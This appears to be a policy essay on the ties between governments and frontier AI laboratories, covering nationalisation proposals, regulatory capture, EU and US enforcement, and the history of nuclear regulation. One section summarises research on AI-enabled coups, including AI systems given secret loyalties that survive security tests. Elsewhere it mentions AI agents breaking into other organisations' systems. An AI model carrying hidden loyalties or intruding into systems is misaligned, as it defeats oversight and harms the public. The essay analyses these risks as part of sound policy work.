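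Inspecting internal use is the hardest of the six functions to separate from regulation, because it is itself a form of regulation. An agency that never regulates the laboratories can still guard their weights. Inspection also works best when the inspectors are present all the time, and nuclear regulation suggests that this is manageable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and moves them on after some years so that they don't lose their independence from the plant. This kind of inspection requires close contact with the company, but it doesn't require the state to seek anything else from it.

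### Plans for closer integration

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for going much further. He predicted that the US government would start some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, as AI approached superintelligence (abilities far beyond any human's). The leading researchers would move to a secure site. The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

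He gave three main reasons. He thought only the state could protect the weights from China, and that a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons needed a proper chain of command rather than a chief executive. He also wanted the United States to gain a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous point and work on safety, which a company with four close competitors can hardly do.

The last reason depends on what the government wants the project for. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes an official commission on US–China relations, which in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. If Congress funded a project to win a race, the people running it would find it politically difficult to stop and think, even with a comfortable lead.

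The researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted a slower process, which they called "soft nationalization". They thought a full takeover was legally and politically unlikely in an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding. They expected the government to pull one policy lever after another as its worries about national security grew, and they listed 13 sets of such levers. Each set ran from fairly ordinary regulation to something close to full control. For customers, a government might go through four steps:

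1. It asks laboratories to disclose their main customers.
2. It requires them to check customers' identities.
3. It approves important contracts in advance.
4. It distributes the models itself.

Cheng and Katzke forecast this but did not recommend any of it. They seem to have been right about the direction. If the government did approve GPT-5.6's first customers, it came close to the third step, apparently without requiring the first two, which would suggest that the steps do not have to come in order. Cheng and Katzke also expected the line between regulation and nationalisation to blur, which is much of what the critics fear.

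Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together in a public-private partnership. They would start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce AI chips would be the main reason to join. Belfield thinks such a project could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than one run by large technology companies or a single country.

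The allies could be a check, since an American president could not order them to go along with an abuse. But Belfield's own proposals for regulation weaken the case for the partnership. He would require companies to announce large training runs in advance and eventually to get approval for them, and he would deny advanced chips to those that refused. If that worked, governments could stop a dangerous run without owning or managing any part of it. His best remaining argument is cost. He estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which would leave only the richest companies and states able to compete.

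Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government project safer if one happens, without taking a position on whether to centralise. She proposes seven safety features based on interviews with experts. The most important is a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a separate team would try to reduce it. Employees with safety concerns could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

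These are good ideas, and lawmakers could require most of them from a private laboratory. They are less secure inside a government project, because the president and Congress would own the project as well as enforce its rules.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the case for merging the laboratories. They conclude that it is very unclear whether a merger would do good or harm, but their best guess is "probably net bad". They call the work a rough research note.

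On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and the best government help. But it would also be a more attractive target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that each of five laboratories has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is:

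1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A merged project with the same defences would face a 5% risk of theft if spies tried no harder than before. If spies concentrated their efforts on it and pushed the risk above 23%, the combined risk for the five separate laboratories, the merger would make theft more likely. The state could instead help each of the five laboratories cut its risk to 1%. The combined risk would then be about 5%, as low as in the best case for the merger, and the country would still have five laboratories. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though they add that they are not security experts.

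The effect on racing is just as uncertain. A single Western project would remove most of the competition among American companies, and that competition can tempt them to neglect safety. But competition also gives companies a reason to examine one another's products and publish safety research. Regulation could also reduce the worst of the racing. Pooling all the computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to be careful, but it might also lead China to pool its own.

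Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, which would leave everyone else weaker in comparison. And it would be closer to the government, partly because it would not have to share the president's attention with rival projects. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a well-designed project could have checks on its power, but they doubt that the checks would hold once the project was strong enough to ignore them. A government project can stop sharing its technology if its policy changes, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling to survive.

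They give much less attention to another argument for merging, which is that each extra laboratory adds another chance that somebody builds a system nobody can control, however good the average laboratory is. Their answer rests partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who thought the risk was 50% might reasonably accept a large concentration of power to reduce it, but would still need to show that one rushed government project was less likely to lose control than several regulated ones.

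Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later explored whether governments should develop AGI together. One model it considered was Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites. Following that model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

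### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar went further in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and they can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone inside an AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty, which stays hidden through security tests and takes effect once the military has deployed them.
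- A few officials or executives have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattacks, and use them to gain power step by step.

The third danger bears most directly on plans for integration, because good security seems to require secrecy and a small circle of users. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI projects to write and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, to check their systems for secret loyalties, and to share the best systems with several institutions. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

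The argument concerns AI much more capable than the models of 2026, and nobody has attempted such a coup. But it is a reason to examine arrangements that look harmless now. The June 2026 order offers the government a month of early access, which does not threaten the constitution while the model only finds software flaws. That access would be a threat if the system could plan a seizure of power, and the order gives no comparable access to Congress or the courts.

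Separation has already mattered in a less extreme case. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and other customers. In a merged project, the same objection would have come from an employee, whom the government could have overruled or dismissed.

### Which channels can stay separate

Protecting model weights, exchanging threat intelligence and handling the first hours of an emergency do require trust between companies and security agencies. Lawmakers can keep much of the information companies share away from regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, as Congress passed it in 2015, generally barred government bodies from using threat data that companies shared under it to take action against those companies' lawful activities, though officials could still use the data to inform rules about cyber threats.

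A barrier of this kind can improve safety as well as independence. After Amazon's discovery led to the shutdown of Fable 5, any company that finds a flaw in its own model has a reason to hesitate before telling the government. It would report the flaw sooner if the people it told could help fix it but could not punish the company for reporting it. The protection cannot be absolute, because a company could then report a disaster to these people to hide it from the regulator. Requiring companies to report serious incidents separately to the regulator would mostly prevent this.

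The regulator's tasks are to test models, inspect how laboratories use them internally, and order a halt when necessary. These tasks require access to the laboratories, secure rooms, and staff with security clearances. They do not require the state to help a laboratory choose its customers, supply it with electricity in return for information, or build models with it. Safety therefore requires close cooperation in only a few areas, and full integration would mostly give the state more reasons to protect the product it is supposed to judge.

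The case for integration would be stronger if a stolen model could shift the balance of power between countries and only a government site could keep it safe. The state might then have to provide guards and secure buildings, and a laboratory working at a government site would find it harder to refuse the state's demands. But a model that powerful would also be the most dangerous one to leave under the control of a few officials and executives. Aschenbrenner's argument and the argument about coups both grow stronger as AI improves, so greater capability does not by itself justify a merger.

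## Whether regulation creates the ties

Governments and AI laboratories have grown close in several countries. Critics who hold regulation responsible may be making any of three claims:

1. Regulation causes fusion. Officials and companies become dependent on each other because the rules make them deal with each other.
2. Regulation fails to undo fusion. The two sides are close for other reasons, such as military contracts, and rules do not separate them.
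3. Regulation protects fusion. Rules make an existing partnership look respectable and keep out rivals that might upset it.

Only the claim that regulation causes fusion is a reason not to regulate at all. Rules that fail to undo fusion may still prevent accidents, and rules that protect the leading companies could perhaps be rewritten to avoid this.

If regulation causes fusion, ties between the state and AI companies should form after the rules take effect, be closest where the rules are strictest, and weaken when a government repeals the rules. If regulation merely fails to undo fusion, repeal should change little, and regulators should treat companies with large government contracts more leniently than others. If regulation protects fusion, the leading laboratories should support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

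### Ties without rules, and against them

In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, the main federal rule on AI. Later that year the Pentagon made agreements with four AI laboratories, and the Army commissioned technology executives as officers. Ties between government and the industry grew after the rule was repealed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if regulation were their main cause.

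The repeal of the Biden order does not isolate the effect of regulation, because the models also improved and a new president took office. The testing agreements are one channel with a partly regulatory origin, because the first ones date from the time of the order. But they outlasted the order, and the Trump administration added more.

Some companies have offered to work closely with the federal government as an alternative to regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the administration to shield it from state laws on the security of frontier models. In return, it offered to work voluntarily with officials on national security risks, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. OpenAI also suggested that the government could make it easier for cooperating companies to win contracts.

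The federal government has also taken the industry's side against states. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

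A critic could answer that the threat of regulation brought these allies together. That may be true, but a state that abandoned regulation for this reason would give the allies what they wanted.

### Four jurisdictions

| | Binding rules for frontier models | Ties between the state and leading laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Few. There is no federal law, but California has one in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect later. | Strong. They include military contracts, testing agreements and a say in who gets some new models first. |
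| European Union | Yes. Duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. | Weaker with the American laboratories. France is close to Mistral. |
| United Kingdom | No law on frontier AI. | Close. UK AISI tests models, and ministers have signed agreements on using AI in public services. |
| China | Yes. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering some chatbots to the public. | Strong but one-sided. The state can compel companies far more easily than they can resist. |

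The EU has the strictest rules of the three democratic cases but seems to have the weakest ties between state and industry, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strict rules produced close ties. Britain has close ties and no frontier AI law. China has both strict rules and close ties, but the Communist Party's power over business is much older than its rules on chatbots.

Four cases are far too few to settle whether regulation creates the ties. If two of four countries have strict rules and two have strong ties, six different pairs could be the ones with strong ties, so chance alone would pick the two strictly regulated countries one time in six. Even a perfect match would therefore prove little, and the real cases don't match perfectly in either direction.

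Cause and effect may also run the other way. Europe may have been able to pass strict rules because it had few laboratories of its own to protect. France's attempt to weaken the AI Act once it had Mistral supports this. The United States and China have most of the leading laboratories and the largest military budgets, and either fact could explain strong ties regardless of regulation.

The cases also influence one another. Abiri notes that the Trump administration has pressed allies to deregulate, so European policy is partly a response to American policy. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and officials and executives usually take years to come to sympathise with each other.

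Better evidence would come from changes within one jurisdiction. The EU is a good place to look because its AI Office oversees both Mistral and the American laboratories. If the office becomes steadily gentler with all of them over the next five years, the claim that regulation causes fusion will look stronger. If it is gentle only with Mistral, national favouritism would be the better explanation.

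### How Europe has used its powers

In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

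Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Companies do not have to answer a "simple" request about some AI systems, but Mondaq describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as legally binding. A developer that ignores one risks a fine, which for serious breaches can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

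The AI Office has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more information than they volunteered. Both had handed over documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November, it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

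This opposition is mild. The Commission was still asking questions in late November, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes model testing from its scope. In an open letter, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

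European enforcement has also created some ties. The Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information than those that don't. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action.

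These arrangements give both sides a reason to stay on good terms, as the first claim predicts. But they also resemble the cooperative regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Whether they amount to fusion depends on whether the Commission punishes a company that stops cooperating, and it has not yet had to show that it will.

### Opposition in the United States

In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over safety (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to an Axios source quoted in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives. Eight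 state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the news of the subpoenas, alleging that it had broken consumer protection laws.

These cases show that American authorities can still oppose the laboratories, but they provide little evidence about the effects of frontier AI regulation. The FTC and the attorneys general are using consumer protection law, which applies to nearly every business and needs no continuing relationship with a laboratory. Adam Thierer, who prefers generally applicable rules, could cite them to support his view. The FTC has also helped the industry. In July it proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws.

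The states have gone further than Washington in writing rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires a state official to approve a model before release, so state officials and laboratories need not deal with each other often.

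The penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeated ones. The laws probably have more effect through the information they make companies disclose. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, its employees, competitors and customers can all see that it did not follow it.

Parts of the industry have spent heavily to prevent such laws. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the other side. The laboratories therefore disagree about regulation, and a government could not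 please all of them.

Opponents of state AI rules have often lost. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The following spring, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In a federal system, fusion with one part of government can leave other parts free to object, and the industry's close relations with the White House did not give it control over Congress or the states.

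CCIA also appeals to the government's finances. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, with more than 90% coming from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions, but a finance minister who believed it would have a strong reason to side with the industry.

### Companies that ask for rules

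Companies seldom ask for rules they expect to lose money by, so the first evidence for the claim that regulation protects fusion is that AI companies have asked for it, which is awkward for supporters of regulation. According to Mint, by September 2026 the heads of leading laboratories were asking for more government intervention, and OpenAI wanted to propose a way to report its models' misbehaviour to the federal government.

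Cheaper competitors give American AI companies a possible motive for wanting to slow development. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer, and many of the best ones are Chinese. A Mozilla report in September estimated that these models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke of King's College London, who studies Chinese AI governance, called it "very suspicious timing" that American companies wanted to slow development. She thinks they have genuine safety concerns as well as commercial ones.

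Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also accepts that many of the companies' fears are sincere. But he warned in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". He objects to companies deciding what counts as safe and who may compete. He supports regulation by public authorities and recommends the duties in the EU's AI Act as a model, so his warning gives little support to the view that safety rules always protect the leading companies.

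A rule can favour the leaders in two ways, the first of which is cost. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by exempting small developers. SB 53, for example, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

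The other way is harder to avoid, because a law that requires monitoring after release burdens open models more than closed ones, even if its drafters never considered competition. A laboratory that runs its model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, repair flaws and switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of this for copies that others have downloaded.

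The same difference also creates a safety problem, since users can remove an open model's refusals and share the altered version. To show that a rule shields incumbents, critics therefore have to show both that it puts open models at a disadvantage and that a rule with less effect on competition would have provided the same safety.

The companies' past demands only partly fit the protection theory. In March 2025, OpenAI opposed mandatory testing and safety standards, and Google wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Only Anthropic thought developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of serious national security risks. Transformer concluded that the companies had obviously not raised fears about AI to get rules that would keep out competitors. That was a reasonable inference at the time, but it does not cover the companies' position 18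 months later. By then, open models had narrowed the gap with the companies' own, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Either development could explain why the companies wanted more government involvement.

### A floor or a ceiling

A company that asks for a federal law may want fewer rules. The FRONTIER Act, as two House members introduced it in July 2026, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws in these areas. An earlier House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate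 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard. States could keep more protective laws, but the federal rules would override weaker ones. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

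The revision is a fairly good test of what each company wants. A laboratory that supports a federal floor accepts new duties without relief from the old ones, while one that supports a federal law only if it overrides the states may mainly want relief. A company can have an innocent reason to prefer the override, since CCIA is right that conflicting definitions and duties are expensive, especially for small firms. But a company worried only about conflicts could accept one strict national standard, matched to the strongest state law.

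### What would remain without regulation

Suppose that every government repealed its AI-specific rules tomorrow. Of the six channels through which dependence can arise, most would stay open.

Without regulation, armies and intelligence agencies would still buy AI models for fighting and spying. Governments could still take shares in laboratories for the income or to help a national champion. Staff would still move between government and the companies, although companies would pay less for people whose main skill was understanding the rules. Officials would still rely on company expertise whenever they bought a model or investigated an attack.

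Model-access agreements would probably survive as well. They are already voluntary, and officials want early access for reasons besides safety. The agreements might become less attractive to laboratories that signed them to prevent stricter rules.

Company-funded oversight is the channel most likely to close without regulation, because a company has much less reason to pay for an inspector if nobody is threatening to send another one. Even this channel depends only loosely on regulation, since the companies accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord though no law required them to.

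Abolishing regulation would therefore close at most one channel and narrow two or three others. This is strong evidence that fusion can arise without regulation, but much weaker evidence that regulation does not contribute to it.

### When a launch needs a signature

Critics can accept all this and still object to a law that would require official approval before each model release. Most existing American and European rules let a company release its model first and answer questions later. An approval requirement would create a channel that hardly exists now, and it would probably be stronger than the other six.

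If a new model needed approval before release, the company's income would depend on an official's decision. For a model expected to earn $20 billion in its first year, each week of delay would cost the company about $385 million, so it would be worth spending a small part of that on lobbyists, former officials and favours to the government. The official would also have a reason to defend the model after approving it, since ordering a recall would mean admitting a mistake. A few months later, the same official would face the company again over its next model.

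Nvidia is the best recent example of such a channel, although it sells chips rather than frontier models. It needs export licences to sell its advanced chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

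The relationship may also have affected enforcement. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. The transfer does not prove that anyone did Nvidia a favour, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

Without the licence requirement, Huang would have had much less reason to court the president. Regulation does seem to have caused a tie in this case, so the first of the three claims is sometimes true.

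But in the Nvidia case, Huang had something to lobby for because officials could approve or refuse each customer for reasons of foreign policy. A flat ban would leave much less to negotiate. Members of Congress from both parties responded to the scandal around Huang by supporting stricter chip controls, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. An approval law for AI models could give officials wide discretion, very little, or something in between, depending on how precisely it specified the tests a model had to pass.

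Critics also have to compare regulation with the current situation. In June 2026, American officials held back models made by Anthropic and OpenAI even though the country had no licensing law for AI. A law with stated tests and a right of appeal might give officials less to bargain with than they have now, though one that only made the June arrangements permanent would confirm the critics' fears.

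Evidence from the four jurisdictions does not show which is more likely. The EU can have a dangerous model withdrawn but does not approve models before release. China requires approval for some products, but its courts and regulators both answer to the Communist Party. No country with independent courts has yet run a compulsory approval system for frontier AI models.

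## Keeping the regulator apart from the promoter

The United States has required official approval for private nuclear reactors since 1954. For the first 20 years, the agency that approved them also had to promote nuclear power. An agency that must both promote and regulate an industry has a dual mandate, and the Commerce Department is close to having one for AI.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

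Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project from the army. At first the government owned all the reactors, so there was no private industry to regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence. The AEC then had to encourage this new industry and protect the public from it, while still making nuclear weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the agency that later took over nuclear regulation, argue that these duties were in many ways incompatible, and that the AEC put the military and promotional ones first.

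One of the first licences shows the conflict. In 1956 a group of power companies wanted to build an experimental reactor called Fermi 1 between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC, eager to see private reactors built, issued the construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish their report. Labour unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, although no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

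A larger dispute began around 1970 over emergency cooling, which has to flood a reactor's core with water if a main pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the water never reached the core. The AEC division in charge of this safety research also developed new reactors, and it had given priority to one type, the breeder. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, critics showed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted its cooling rules.

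By then the AEC had a new chairman, James Schlesinger, who had told the industry in 1971 that the agency would act as a referee and stop solving companies' problems for them. A new leader can therefore correct some of the bias, but the correction lasts only as long as the leader stays. Many people had also stopped trusting the agency. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress declared that separating the AEC's regulatory work from its other work was in the public interest. The House approved the final text 372 to 1. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and another agency took over weapons and reactor development.

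After the split, the officials who licensed reactors were no longer responsible for getting them built. But the NRC began with mostly the same staff and rules. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

Others came to think the NRC was too strict. In 2024, Congress told it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. The next year, Trump set deadlines for its licensing decisions and dismissed one of its commissioners. The split removed the conflict of interest inside the agency, but it did not stop presidents and Congress from pressing the regulator to help the industry.

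The history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gives critics of frontier AI regulation less support than it may seem to. The AEC had been developing reactors for years before it had any private ones to license, so the interest in the industry that weakened its regulation did not come from regulating.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Trump gave it the job of coordinating federal work to keep the country in the lead on AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it with three others:

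- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which also enforces competition law and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who negotiated with Anthropic over military use of Claude
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, who came from Marc Andreessen's investment firm.

The Force brings together people who use the models, people who buy them and people who investigate their makers, and gives them all the goal of keeping America ahead. Ferguson has to decide whether to act against companies whose success he is also supposed to support. Intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

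Unlike the AEC, the Force seems to be a committee that coordinates and advises, and nothing public shows that it can license anything. But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the White House has released little detail, and most of what outsiders know about the Force's charter comes from press reports. These reports do not say whether the Force can direct an agency, delay an investigation or see the test results that CAISI no longer publishes.

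According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter requires the Force to review the risks of AI and how companies report security breaches, and to recommend better responses under the government's existing powers. The Force will also consider the dangers of excessive regulation and whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches. Its report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement.

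Clayton may be less friendly to the companies than his task suggests. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he chaired it from 2017 to 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. However, he also told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review quotes the task force's six duties. Some are administrative, such as preventing two offices from pursuing the same case. Another is to advise on laws that "promote SI innovation without burdensome regulation". The task force is also the department's main contact with Clayton's Force.

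The memorandum says that, if the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening an AI investigation and again before bringing charges or settling. They do not appear to need its approval. National Law Review expects the notices to slow investigations and give company lawyers another office to approach. News of an investigation could also reach the Force through the task force, though the quoted passages neither require nor forbid that. As of early December, there was no public evidence that either body had interfered in a case.

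### Six remedies and their costs

**A separate regulator.** Congress could move AI regulation out of any department that buys AI, promotes the industry or holds shares in it. This would weaken the influence of contracts and shareholdings, because the officials deciding whether to block a model would lose nothing by doing so. A new agency would need its own secure rooms and cleared staff, and for some years it would probably have less expertise than the NSA. It would also have no powerful department to defend its budget. Separation would protect the agency from the commerce secretary but not from the White House, since the president can now dismiss the head of any federal regulator.

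If the law required laboratories to hand over models, logs and training records, they could no longer punish a strict tester by withholding the next model. This would remove most of the dependence that voluntary access agreements create. But a company may then hand over only what the law lists, when it might otherwise have volunteered something the regulator did not know to ask for. Government copies of models and records would also give spies another target.

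Requiring a regulator to publish its findings and reasons makes favours of every kind easier to notice, though it does not close any one channel for them. After the dispute over the Fermi reactor, Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission to publish its safety advisers' reports on reactors and to hold public hearings. An AI regulator would have to leave out anything that could help attackers, and its officials might write cautiously to protect themselves in court. The requirement should cover approvals as well as refusals, because a regulator that has grown too close to a company will mostly favour it by approving its models.

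**Rights for public-interest groups.** Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, under which an outside group could challenge a regulator that had become too lenient. Nuclear power shows both the benefit and the drawback of such challenges. In 1971 a citizens' group in Maryland won a ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was not properly following a new environmental law. The AEC had to rewrite its rules, and licensing slowed for more than a year.

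A company could also secretly fund a group to hold up a competitor's model. American courts generally hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury or soon will, and before a model is released it is hard to show who it will injure. A right to see the regulator's evidence and demand a written answer would be easier to grant than a right to sue.

If federal agencies, states and Congress can each act independently, a company gains less from winning over any one of them. For three decades, a single joint committee handled nearly all nuclear legislation in Congress, and it promoted nuclear power enthusiastically until Congress abolished it in 1977. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Chris Van Hollen has backed a joint committee on AI, while some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own authority. Their motives may be selfish, but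 the nuclear committee's record is a good reason to leave AI with several committees. The drawbacks are that companies can receive conflicting orders and that one hostile overseer could keep a useful model off the market.

Judges who review a government's decision to block a model can protect a company from officials who use safety as an excuse to punish it. If companies trust the courts to do this, they have less reason to seek officials' favor. But a judge may take weeks to decide while a dangerous model stays in use, or may defer to the government, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. Letting an order take effect at once and expire unless officials justify it would reduce the risk from delay, but judges could still defer to the government.

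None of the six does much about officials who hope for a job at a laboratory, which is what cooling-off rules are for.

### The bills after the election

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The table compares it with the six remedies, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Most of the other proposals come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

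| Remedy | FRONTIER Act, July version | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator | No. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules, and the commerce secretary could suspend models. | Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency. |
| Access by statute | Partly. Private auditors and verifiers would get records, staff and systems. The summary mentions no right for officials to test models themselves. | Senator Mark Warner wants a testing process led by NIST. |
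| Published findings and reasons | Partly. Companies would publish audit reports with cuts. Orders to suspend a model would state their basis and go to Congress. | Senator Maria Cantwell would make developers report serious incidents promptly. |
| Rights for public-interest groups | None in the summary. | Two bills would create grounds for suing over hacking by AI agents. |
| Several overseers | Weak. State attorneys general could sue, but states could not add their own frontier safety duties. | Trahan's November revision would keep stronger state laws. Representative Ted Lieu would let the homeland security secretary order shutdowns. |
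| Court review | Yes, in Washington's federal courts. | Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order before any suspension. |

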